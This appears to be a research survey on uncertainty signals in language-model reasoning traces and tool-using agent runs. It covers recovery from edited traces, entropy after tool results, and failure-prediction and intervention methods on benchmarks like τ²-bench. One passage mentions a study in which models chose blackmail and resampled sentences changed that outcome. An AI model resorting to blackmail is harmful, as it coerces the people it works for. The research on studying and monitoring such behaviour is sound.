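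In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations were correct for nearly every problem. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often. In a test with edits made 30 per cent of the way through each trace, the smallest model recovered from 65 per cent of the edits to its own traces. The larger QwQ-32B recovered from 97 per cent when it continued the same edited traces.

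These results are compatible with the evidence for forking points. The researchers used only problems that all the models had solved, while Bogdan and colleagues chose ones that their model often failed. Most of the edits changed only one step, so the correct work before it was still available. An edit near the end may have come after the model had written the answer.

The edits may also have been too easy to recognise as foreign. In the blackmail study, Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with a similar purpose that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. A model's recovery from a Wikipedia paragraph is therefore weak evidence that it would recover from its own plausible mistake.

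Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover from edits. They made up about 15 per cent of sentences in unaltered traces, and this share rose for about five sentences after most edits. Paraphrasing instead cut the share to about 8 per cent. It also caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, even though it preserved the meaning.

Von Recum and colleagues tested whether doubt itself helps by adding "Wait" after each edit on logic problems. Recovery rose by 20.5 percentage points after an early switch to an unrelated topic, but by at most about 3 points after the other edits, including paraphrasing. The gain after paraphrasing may be small because one word isn't enough to restore a cautious style, or because paraphrasing does harm in another way.

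Recovery can also take a lot of extra text. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made traces 53 to 167 per cent longer in seven of the models, and more than 600 per cent longer in the other two.

Smaller models can be much more fragile. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters, and found that inserted mathematical errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50 to 60 per cent.

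### Cheaper ways to find important steps

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like a signal that finds the same steps with less. Token entropy is an obvious candidate, but it also reflects choices of wording. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) describes a case where one position has higher entropy than another whose content is 16 times as uncertain.

A sudden rise in entropy may work better. For each MATH-500 problem, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) compares five points from the tenth of positions with the largest rises and five from the tenth with the smallest changes or largest falls. It generates sixteen continuations from each point, and those that follow large rises vary more in both text and conclusions. This shows that the answer is still unsettled at those points, but it doesn't show that the next token changes the answer. Comparing the answer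 distributions just before and just after each rise would test this directly.

*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses the model's confidence to choose where to branch. On AIME 2024, 83 per cent of the chosen points were in or just after a key reasoning step. We can't tell whether this is better than chance without knowing how much of the text consists of such steps.

A step's wording is a poor guide to how much it changes the answer. In one trace that Du and colleagues studied, a sentence suggesting an error in the coordinates of a point raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent, while a similar sentence suggesting an error in the problem setup had no effect. Language models asked to pick out consequential steps did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the limit set by sampling noise. Further training brought a model close to that limit on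 incorrect traces, but not on correct ones.

Signals from inside the network have given mixed results. Bogdan and colleagues identified sentences that received unusually strong attention from later text (attention controls how much a model uses each earlier token). This attention had a correlation of only 0.22 with a sentence's effect on later sentences, though attention also depends on a sentence's position, which complicates the comparison. They also blocked attention to one sentence at a time, and the effects on later sentences had a correlation of 0.20 with the effects found by resampling.

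In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026), probes identified important steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy in five reasoning models. A language model reading the text reached at most 60 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The probes could identify these steps before the model had written any later ones.

But this study defines a step as important if removing it prevents the model from giving the correct answer when forced to answer. A routine calculation can be important in this sense even if the model would write it every time, and resampling would then show almost no effect. The labels also came from ranking steps by their influence inside the network, which may favour probes, although the researchers checked this with other labels.

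That procedure was only slightly better than removing steps in random order. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of problems, it cut the reasoning to 23.0 per cent of its steps, compared with 26.2 per cent for random removal and 31.7 per cent when a language model chose the order. Testing the probes against resampled answer distributions would show whether they can also find the steps that change the answer.

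## How uncertainty changes when reasoning spans many turns

In the studies so far, a trace starts with one question and ends with one answer, and the model writes everything in between. An agent, by contrast, is a model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and often by talking with a user. The whole sequence of turns, tool calls and results is called an agent run. Text from outside arrives between stretches of reasoning, so a change in uncertainty can come from the reasoning, the new text or both.

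### Four mechanisms in one booking

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) describes four mechanisms that limit methods designed for single answers. In an invented task that illustrates them, a user asks an agent on Monday 4 May to book a train to Turin for "next Friday" and a hotel near a conference venue. The user means 15 May, but the agent assumes 8 May.

Early errors compound because they shape later inputs. Suppose an agent books a train for the wrong date, then copies that date from the ticket into a hotel search. The search is correct given the ticket, and the model may write it with very low token entropy. Small risks add up even when errors are independent. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a run succeeds about 90 per cent of the time with 10 steps, 61 per cent with 50 and 37 per cent with 100.

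Because errors can be linked, accurate confidence at every step is also not enough to determine the chance that the run succeeds. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident in each of the two dates, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. Both are right 81 per cent of the time if the errors are independent, 90 per cent if they always occur together and 80 per cent if they never occur together.

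Tools bring in uncertainty from outside the model. A search may show one seat left on a train, and none when repeated a minute later. Sampling the model many times after the first search wouldn't reveal the change, because every sample would rely on the first result. A single confidence score also can't show whether the model is unsure what to do or has two sources that disagree.

Feedback often comes late. If a model books a ticket for the wrong date, the user may not notice until the ticket arrives, and whether a flexible ticket was worth the extra money depends on later events. Without a label for each step, researchers can't compute a step-level AUROC. They can instead resample the run from one point and count the successes, but each continuation has to start from the same state of the outside world, which usually requires a simulator.

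Many bookings would satisfy the user, so there is no single final answer. Computing answer entropy would require a rule for which outcomes count as the same. Comparing the text of the actions isn't enough, because two different database queries can return the same result, and one query can return different results at different times.

Even an accurate estimate of risk isn't enough to determine the best action. Suppose an agent is booking a ticket and there is a 10 per cent chance that the date is wrong. Asking the user would settle it but take time worth 5 euros. If cancelling costs 2 euros, booking without asking loses 0.20 euros on average, so the agent should go ahead. If the ticket costs 120 euros and is non-refundable, the expected loss is 12 euros, so the agent should ask. Lin and colleagues call the expected benefit of stepping in, compared with carrying on, the intervention advantage.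 It is −4.80 euros in the first case and 7 euros in the second, although the risk of error is the same.

### Confidence and entropy across a conversation

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on guessing games and quiz questions that reveal clues one at a time. In one game, the model tries to name a city as it learns, for example, that the city is inland and then that it has a tropical climate. The conversations were fixed in advance, so the models only had to guess and give their confidence at each turn.

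The researchers measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy at each stage of the conversation. They also used Kendall's τ to measure whether confidence rose. τ is the number of pairs of turns in which the later confidence is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For confidences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

In the city game, Llama 3.1 8B was right 14.5 per cent of the time. Its stated confidence was off by 75 percentage points on average and had a τ of −0.07, so it didn't rise as the clues accumulated. Agreement among repeated samples was off by 38 points and had a τ of 0.09. The researchers' own method, which is to ask the model whether the clues are enough to show that its answer is the only correct one, was off by 35 points but had a τ of 0.69. On the other three datasets, sample agreement was better calibrated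 than this method.

However, even a perfect reasoner can become less confident after a useful clue, so a τ of 1 isn't the right target. Suppose the reasoner gives one city a probability of 0.6 and four others 0.1 each. If the next clue rules out the first city, the other four rise to 0.25 each, and confidence in the best guess falls from 0.6 to 0.25. Useful information can lower this confidence in a particular conversation, though not on average.

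Zhang and colleagues replaced a clue with an exchange that revealed nothing, to separate the effect of new information from the effect of an extra turn. Their method distinguished real clues from this filler better than the other methods. When they gave models the same clues in a single message, accuracy was about the same as in the conversation but confidence behaved quite differently, so splitting the clues across turns can itself affect confidence.

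*ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) averages token entropy over each response and treats a sharp rise from one turn to the next as a sign that the model is no longer interpreting the conversation correctly. Restarting the conversation at these rises improved results more than restarting it at random points. But average entropy also depends on what the turn requires. A one-line confirmation and a description of six hotels can differ in entropy even if the model interprets the user's messages equally well in both.

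### Token entropy after a tool result

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, ran a pilot study with two agents, one using a search engine and the other a Python interpreter. Token entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, exceeding its level during the early reasoning. The rise was larger after search results than after Python output. The researchers suggest that entropy rises because text from outside differs from the model's own writing, and that it rises more after searches because search results vary more than the numbers a program returns. The two agents also did different tasks, which could contribute to the difference.

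Some of the rise in uncertainty after a tool result may come from starting a new passage, which can open in many ways, rather than from the result's content. Grünefeld and colleagues found some of their largest peaks at the start of a trace, where there was no tool result. Inserting a result that contains no new information, as in the filler test above, would show how much of the rise comes from starting a new passage.

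Entropy may also fall over the passage as a whole. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the average token entropy of the reasoning before and after each tool call in two 8-billion-parameter models. Another language model judged whether each call was good or poor. The table gives the average change in nats.

| Model | Calls | Mathematics | Search | Deep search | Average |
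|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Good | −0.037 | −0.014 | −0.023 | −0.025 |
| Qwen3 | Poor | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| Llama 3.1 | Good | −0.041 | 0.001 | −0.030 | −0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 | Poor | −0.001 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Entropy usually fell after good calls and rose after poor ones, though Llama's good search calls were an exception, and the changes were small. When entropy fell, it fell by nearly as large a proportion after poor calls as after good ones. A fall after one call is therefore weak evidence that the call was useful.

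The two studies are compatible because they average over different stretches of text. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens before a tool call with an average entropy of 0.30 nats. After the result, the first 30 tokens average 0.60 and the next 170 average 0.20. Entropy doubles at first, but the average over all 200 tokens after the result falls to 0.26.

A fall in entropy doesn't show that the run is going well either. Zhou and colleagues found that entropy often fell after tool results, both in runs that ended correctly and in runs that didn't. In the booking example, a list of trains for 8 May would settle the agent's choice of train without correcting the date. Zhou and colleagues also calculated entropy from only the most likely tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, so their measurements miss any uncertainty spread over the other tokens.

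The pattern also depended on the harness, the program that organises the model's calls, runs the tools and keeps the history. With the harness OpenClaw, Gemma-4-31B's average entropy was highest in runs with one tool call and lower in runs with more, whether or not the answer was right. With OpenCode, entropy in runs with wrong answers peaked at about four calls. These results compare different runs, so they don't show how entropy changes within a single run.

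Most high-entropy tokens may still lie far from tool results. For example, suppose a 2,000-token run includes three tool results, and 40 per cent of the 30 tokens after each result have high entropy, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Then 36 high-entropy tokens follow the results and 191 lie elsewhere. In *APPO*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found high-entropy tokens spread throughout the reasoning. When they generated continuations from different tokens, those from high-entropy tokens didn't consistently have more uncertain outcomes, which again suggests that some spikes reflect only wording.

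Uncertain turns may also cluster. In *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that 56.5 per cent of high-entropy tool turns during a search agent's training were next to another one, in sequences of up to six. Whether this exceeds chance depends on how common such turns are. If 34 per cent of turns had high entropy and occurred independently, a high-entropy turn with turns before and after it would have at least one high-entropy neighbour 56 per cent of the time (1 − 0.66²).

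Xu and colleagues found the two-phase pattern in single traces by measuring uncertainty about the final answer. A rise and fall in uncertainty about the next token after each result therefore doesn't show that their pattern repeats within each turn, and no published study appears to have tested whether it does. In most turns of an agent run, the model is choosing its next action rather than a final answer, so a test could stop the reasoning at regular intervals, force the model to choose its next tool call, and measure how uncertain that choice is.

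### Repetition and stagnation

In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. They first tested two common measures of confidence with Qwen3.5-27B. The model's stated confidence predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.485 on airline tasks and 0.523 on retail tasks, close to chance. The probability the model gave to its own text had AUROCs of 0.205 on airline tasks and 0.301 on retail tasks.

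An AUROC of 0.205 is far below chance, although the paper describes both measures as close to it. Failed runs usually had higher probabilities than successful ones, and reversing the score would give 0.795. Repetition could explain this, because a model can easily predict text when it is repeating itself. But the result may not be stable, since the paper's main experiment gives 0.547 for the same measure, model and benchmark.

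In each failed run, the researchers then picked out the step with the highest risk score. These steps occurred throughout the runs, not only near the end, and had an average repetition score of 0.981 and an average stagnation score of 0.883. Judging by their names, the first score measures similarity to earlier steps and the second measures lack of progress, but the paper gives no formula for either. The researchers explain only that they detect repeated steps by comparing numerical representations of the steps' text and checking whether the steps call the same tool with the same inputs.

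The paper doesn't report scores for successful runs, so the high scores in failed runs don't by themselves show that repetition predicts failure. Successful runs might score highly too, because steps in the same task often resemble each other. Choosing the step with the highest risk is also a problem if the risk score gives weight to repetition, as it does in the paper's main method, because the chosen step will then tend to be repetitive.

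Zhou and colleagues defined repetition more strictly, as at least two cycles of the same reasoning or action without new evidence or progress. This excludes justified retries and independent checks. In the booking, searching three times for the same sold-out train would count, but checking three different departure times wouldn't. GPT-5.6-sol found such cycles in 67 per cent of 2,857 incorrect attempts, some made with tools and some without. The rate varied widely between models. On one benchmark with the same harness, it was 16 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and 66 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. This study also left out correct attempts, so it shows that repetition is common in failures but not how well repetition distinguishes failures from successes.

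### Linking steps to their causes

If an agent relies on an earlier mistake, its current step may look confident although it is likely to be wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore link each step to earlier ones and let uncertainty pass along the links. They use six types of link with fixed strengths:

| Link | How the program detects it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The earlier step comes immediately before | 0.35 |
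| Latest | It is the most recent result or user instruction | 0.75 |
| Repetition | The two steps have similar text or tool calls | 0.95 |
| Progression | Words such as "next" or "therefore" | 0.65 |
| Parallel | Words such as "instead" or "another" | 0.45 |
| Feedback | An error, a timeout or an empty result | 0.85 |

A seventh link connects each step to the original request and adds risk when the two have little in common. The weight of the other links is

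*w* = reliability × strength × 0.8^(age − 1)

where age is the number of steps between the two. Despite its name, reliability measures how much a type of link varies across runs, not how well it predicts failure.

The program calculates *G*, the weighted average of the linked steps' risks, and *m*, an average of all earlier risks that gives more weight to recent steps. It then adds 0.7*G* + 0.3*m* to the current step's own uncertainty. For the model's text, that uncertainty comes from token entropy.

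Suppose the agent repeats a search from two steps ago. The earlier search had a risk of 0.6, the step in between had 0.2, and the new step's own uncertainty is 0.1. If we ignore the link to the request and set both reliabilities to 1, the weights are 0.76 and 0.35. *G* is then 0.47 and *m* is 0.37, so the new step's risk is 0.1 + 0.44, or 0.54. The repeated search gets a high risk score even though the model writes it confidently.

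Under this formula, risk also builds up when nothing goes wrong, because each step adds its own uncertainty to an average of earlier risks. If every step has an uncertainty of 0.1 and is linked only to the step before, the risks of the first three steps are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.29. Longer runs will therefore tend to score higher, which may explain part of the method's success. In one test, the researchers cut the runs off after the same number of steps, which largely removes this effect, and the score still predicted failure better than the alternatives.

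Which links the method uses also seems to matter. With MiniMax-M2.7, the AUROC was 0.718 for the full method, 0.678 without links and 0.681 with random links. On GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks, the method scored about 0.85 among runs chosen to have similarly low entropy, and ordinary probability measures scored about 0.5. Choosing runs this way favours the new method.

### Finding a few decisive episodes

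An average over a long run can hide the steps that decide its outcome. Suppose one run has 38 steps with a risk of 0.3 and two with risks of 2.0 and 1.6. Its average is 0.375, lower than that of an uneventful run with a risk of 0.4 at every step. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, therefore score a run by its riskiest steps, using four signals:

- Surprisal is the average of −log *p* over the tokens written, where *p* is a token's probability. It leaves out common function words, numbers and tokens with a probability above a set threshold.
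- Repetition multiplies the similarity in meaning between a turn and a recent one by the share of content words they have in common, and takes the highest value.
- The tool gap is the difference in meaning between an action and its result.
- The user gap is the difference in meaning between the agent's message and the user's reply.

Multiplying two turns' similarity in meaning by the share of content words they have in common helps to distinguish repeated reasoning from a list of similar items. If two turns have a similarity in meaning of 0.9 and share 90 per cent of their content words, the repetition score is 0.81. Descriptions of two different hotels might be equally close in meaning but share only 30 per cent of their content words, which gives 0.27.

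The other signals can mislead. Surprisal leaves out numbers, so the 8 in "8 May" wouldn't count however improbable it was. The tool gap would also be small, because a search for trains on 8 May returns trains on that date. But a user who answers a long question with "yes" may produce a large gap even though the user and the model understand each other.

The risk of each step is the largest of the four signals after weighting. The run's score combines the average of the riskiest steps with the single highest risk:

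score = (1 − *w*) × (average of the top *K* risks) + *w* × (highest risk)

With *K* = 2 and *w* = 0.5, the first run above scores 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 2.0, or 1.9. The uneventful run scores 0.4.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the probability of a breakdown, which it defines as at least one critical episode. The proof makes two assumptions. The chance of a critical episode at each step must be at most a constant *c* times the measured risk, and the risks outside the top *K* must add up to no more than a constant *η*. The probability of a breakdown is then at most

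*cK* × (expected average of the top *K* risks) + *cη*

The first assumption requires every serious error to produce a warning in at least one of the signals, but the wrong date in the booking might not produce one. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. If *c* is 0.1 and every run has the same risks as the first one above, *η* must be at least 11.4. The limit is then 0.1 × 2 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 11.4, or 1.5, which is no help because a probability can never exceed 1.

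On τ²-bench, the score predicted failure with AUROCs from 0.673 to 0.809 across three models and three types of task, better than the other scores tested. The benchmark has only 50 airline tasks, so the airline results are imprecise. Ma and colleagues later tested the score on the same benchmark with six other models and got AUROCs from 0.528 to 0.763.

Part of this signal comes from the user. For gpt-4.1-mini on airline tasks, signals from the simulated user alone gave an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.602 for those from the agent alone. The score can therefore detect a conversation that is going badly without showing the state of the agent's reasoning.

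The evidence for early warning is weaker than it looks. For gemini-2.5-pro on retail tasks, the score passed its alarm threshold within the first fifth of 97.3 per cent of failed runs. But a low enough threshold would catch every failure, and the paper doesn't report how many successful runs also set off the alarm. The AUROC for these tasks was 0.673. If the scores of failed and successful runs followed bell curves of equal width, catching 97 per cent of failures at that AUROC would mean also flagging about 90 per cent of successful runs.

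Tayebati and colleagues also tested other ways of combining the four signals within a step. Using only the largest signal gave a higher AUROC than adding all four in all nine cases, by 0.03 or less in eight and by 0.105 in the other. Their main claim is about combining steps, which this comparison doesn't test. Keeping the same four signals but averaging over the whole run instead of the riskiest steps would show whether a few decisive episodes carry the information.

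## Tests of uncertainty signals on tool-using agents

Scoring methods designed for agents need links between steps or several hand-picked signals. It is simpler to apply confidence measures developed for single answers to whole runs, although outside text and compounding errors can distort these measures. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested this approach with five models on 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4, a tool-calling benchmark, and on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench.

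### Three families of score

For each task, they recorded one run with greedy decoding and tried to predict whether it succeeded. They used three families of score:

- Token probabilities cover only the tokens of each action (a tool call or a message to the user), not the reasoning before it.
- For self-assessment, the model reads the transcript up to its last action and judges whether it succeeded.
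- Agreement compares the run with three more runs sampled at random. The comparison can use the types of action, the final messages, or another model's judgement of whether the outcomes match.

| Family | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | One pass over the transcript | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement of actions | Three runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
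| Agreement of final messages | Three runs, six comparisons by a small model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement of outcomes | Three runs, three judgements by a language model | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The averages use the best score in each family for each combination of model and dataset, which favours families with many scores. On τ²-bench, picking the best token-probability score for each combination gives an average of 0.62, while using the best single score throughout gives 0.53.

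Token probabilities transferred best to BFCL-v4, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.71 for three of the models. Self-assessment, the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether it had succeeded, did better there, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. On airline tasks, its AUROCs ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Agreement worked best on airline tasks, reaching 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B. However, there are only 50 airline tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B was the only model for which agreement clearly beat self-assessment.

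Many tool-calling interfaces don't expose token probabilities, so the researchers had the models write their actions as text. Measuring agreement requires four times as many runs, while the judge adds only about 0.2 cents per task.

The number of turns in a run is a strong baseline for all of these scores. Ranking shorter runs as more likely to succeed gives an average AUROC of 0.66 over the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench dataset, compared with 0.68 for agreement of outcomes and 0.59 for the probability of "True". Bouchard and Chauhan report turn count alongside the other scores but don't test how much predictive information those scores add to it.

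Agreement between runs can also mean that a model keeps failing in the same way. On τ²-bench, the judge found matching outcomes in 95 per cent of pairs where both runs succeeded, 40 per cent where both failed and 22 per cent where only one succeeded. If these rates held for every task and the model succeeded with probability *p*, a successful run would match another run with probability 0.95*p* + 0.22(1 − *p*), and a failed run with probability 0.22*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*). Below a success rate of about 20 per cent, failed runs would match more often than successful ones, so agreement would be a sign of failure. This fits the result for gpt-4o-mini on telecom tasks, where the model succeeded 11 per cent of the time and the AUROC was 0.34.

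### Combining scores across turns

Suppose a run contains twenty actions with a probability of 0.98 each and one with a probability of 0.30. The mean is 0.95, the minimum is 0.30 and the product is 0.20, so whether the run looks safe or doubtful depends on how the probabilities are combined.

The rule also affects how runs rank against each other, and therefore the AUROC. A second run with 21 actions, each at 0.90, has a mean and a minimum of 0.90 and a product of 0.11. It looks riskier than the first run by the mean and the product, but safer by the minimum.

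The minimum makes sense if one bad action can ruin a run, and the mean makes sense if failure comes from many slightly doubtful actions. The product is the probability of the whole series of actions, given the replies from tools and users. It falls with every extra action, even if none is doubtful. The minimum also tends to be lower in longer runs, just as a maximum tends to be higher in longer traces.

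Bouchard and Chauhan tested six rules, but not the product across turns. The table shows each rule's AUROC when an action's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

| Rule | gpt-4o-mini, retail | gpt-4o-mini, telecom | Qwen3.5-9B, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Average, more weight on early turns | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
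| Minimum | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Average, more weight on late turns | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Last turn | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

For gpt-4o-mini, the minimum is the best rule on retail tasks and the worst on telecom tasks. Run length may partly explain this. Successful retail runs were shorter than failed ones (11.1 turns against 15.7), while successful telecom runs were slightly longer (16.1 against 14.1). The minimum tends to be lower in longer runs, so it would score successes higher in retail and failures higher in telecom.

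Reversing the telecom score would give an AUROC of 0.76, but users would have to know beforehand that it needed reversing. The researchers also tried several more elaborate rules that weighted each turn by its position or by how far the conversation had drifted from the task, but the best of these averaged only 0.43 on τ²-bench.

### Whether, when and how to intervene

Predicting failure during a run is useful only if acting on the prediction improves the result. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B on the benchmarks AppWorld (writing code to operate simulated apps), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (online shopping).

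They restarted each of 1,864 runs after every step except the last, each time adding a message to the agent's context. The message came from one of four sources: the agent's own reflection, a critic that checked the work so far, a stronger model that chose the next action, or an adviser with notes on the agent's common failures. This required about 82,000 continuations, or 44 per run.

The first decision is whether to intervene in a run. On completed AppWorld runs, a classifier using summary statistics of 14 uncertainty measures detected failures with AUROCs of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But intervening with a message at a random step of a successful run lowered its score by an average of up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the source of the message. The message may not have caused all of this loss, because these runs were selected for having succeeded, and a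 second attempt from the same step can fail even without a message.

Gemma completed 69 per cent of the AppWorld tasks. Intervening in every run could therefore lower that rate by up to 9.7 percentage points, and the messages would have to rescue 31 per cent of the failed runs to make up for it. An AUROC of 0.73 makes it possible to target runs that are more likely to fail. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10 per cent of the successful runs also flags 34 per cent of the failed ones. Intervening only in flagged runs would reduce the potential loss to about 1 point, and the messages would need to rescue only 9 per cent of the flagged failures to break even.

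The second decision is when to intervene. The measures that best detected failed runs were not the best at identifying the steps in those runs where intervening would help. The probability of "True" was the most consistent guide to timing, although it was among the weakest detectors of failure for Gemma and was correlated with failure slightly in the wrong direction for Qwen. When the intervention was a message from the adviser, the median rank correlation between this probability and the benefit of intervening at each step was only 0.15.

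Finding the mistake doesn't show when to intervene either. In failed runs that an intervention could rescue, the first step judged wrong was usually in the last third, but intervening helped most in the middle.

The third decision is how to intervene. Results for the four kinds of message agreed moderately on which runs could be rescued, but barely on when to intervene. Choosing the kind of message separately at each step did no better overall than always using the adviser.

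Li, Duan and colleagues then trained a policy called VoS (value of steering) on the measured outcomes. It uses the uncertainty measures and the step's position to predict how much a message from the adviser would change the final score. VoS intervenes at most once, if the predicted gain passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that VoS would interrupt only 5 to 30 per cent of successful training runs. VoS can act during a run or rewind a completed one.

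| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | VoS, rewinding completed runs | VoS, acting during runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

The average gain was 7.8 points and the median was 5.1. VoS beat five existing uncertainty-based triggers in 11 of the 12 settings. Nearly half of the total gain came from Qwen on ALFWorld. In that setting, uncertainty may have contributed little to the gain from intervening during runs, because intervening once in every run, at a step chosen from the training data, already raised the score from 52.5 to 69.0.

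A second attempt can help even without a message, so the researchers restarted runs from the same steps without one and subtracted the resulting change. After this correction, Gemma's gain from rewinding completed ALFWorld runs fell from 10.7 to 5.0 points, and Qwen's 1.1-point gain from acting during AppWorld runs disappeared. VoS also needs new training outcomes for each benchmark, agent and kind of message, so its results don't show that one set of uncertainty patterns works across agents.

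### Explaining the near-chance results

Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, found much weaker prediction on τ²-bench. AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, and many were close to chance. The researchers used complete runs, so missing the end of a run can't explain the result.

The choice of score explains part of the difference. Oh and colleagues averaged token probabilities, entropy or stated confidence over all turns. Bouchard and Chauhan also found that averaged token probabilities did poorly on τ²-bench, so the two studies largely agree where they overlap. The higher AUROCs on AppWorld came from a classifier that combined 14 measures and was trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark.

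Averaging stated confidence over a run can also hide a useful final judgement. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on web research and expert-level questions. Confidence stated at the last step predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. In an average over 32 steps, about the mean run length on one of their benchmarks, that last value has only 3 per cent of the weight.

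The tasks differ too. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on 96.5 per cent of telecom tasks. If it attempted all 114, only about four runs failed, which is too few for a precise AUROC. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) left telecom out of its tests because current agents solve nearly all of the tasks. Some failures in τ²-bench may also come from the simulated user.

Differences between models are harder to isolate because the harness also affects uncertainty signals. Zhou and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B the same questions about images in several harnesses. With OpenCode, many wrong answers came from long runs with low token entropy, whereas with ZeroClaw, wrong runs had higher entropy than correct ones. A threshold chosen for one harness could therefore fail in another, even with the same model.

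### Hard tasks and failing runs

Differences in task difficulty can inflate AUROCs for agents, as they can for single traces. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in only one of ten. Suppose a score gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful attempt, the score ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, which gives an AUROC of 0.90 if ties count as half. Within each task, the AUROC is 0.5 because every attempt has the same score.

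The same problem affects τ²-bench. The researchers scored each run by how often the same agent's other attempts at the task had failed, using nothing from the run itself. The median AUROC of this score was 0.855 across 18 combinations of task type, model and agent setup. An uncertainty score's AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 could therefore come entirely from differences in task difficulty.

Agreement among repeated runs is especially likely to measure difficulty. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten runs per task and compared the actions the agent took in the same situation, even if it reached that situation at different steps. In one household task, five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 agreed on this first action, an agreement of 0.44. After reaching a second countertop, all ten runs took the same actions.

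Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, the combined agreement score had an AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.769 for stated confidence. These figures measure how well the scores predicted whether at least half of a task's ten runs succeeded. All ten runs shared one score, so it can't identify which of them will fail.

### Timing and unfinished runs

The tests differ in how they use timing:

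| Test | Use of timing | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Mean and minimum pool the turns; other rules select or weight turns by position, and one agreement score compares the order of actions | Completed |
| Oh and colleagues | Scores pool all turns; separate curves show average uncertainty over the run | Completed |
| *GraphACM* | Matches actions by situation instead of time | Completed |
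| Li, Duan and colleagues | Failure detection pools the steps; VoS uses step position and changes between steps | Both |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | Measures AUROC at 11 points from start to finish | Cut off at each point |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Measures AUROC after fixed numbers of turns | Unfinished |

The curves from Oh and colleagues did not reliably separate failed runs from successful ones. On telecom tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply in the later part of failed runs.

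In the research tasks, the measures were much weaker predictors before the end of a run. Li, Yu and colleagues found that no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 after 90 per cent of the run. They suggest that agents often abandon one line of search for another, so confidence halfway through may concern a plan they later drop. In the five steps before the last detected change of direction, the correlation between confidence and correctness was less than 0.15. Five steps after the change, it was 0.3 to 0.5.

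Stated confidence was more useful in command-line tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through. Agents changed direction less often in these tasks, perhaps because earlier commands had already altered files. But the tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish whether less switching made stated confidence more useful.

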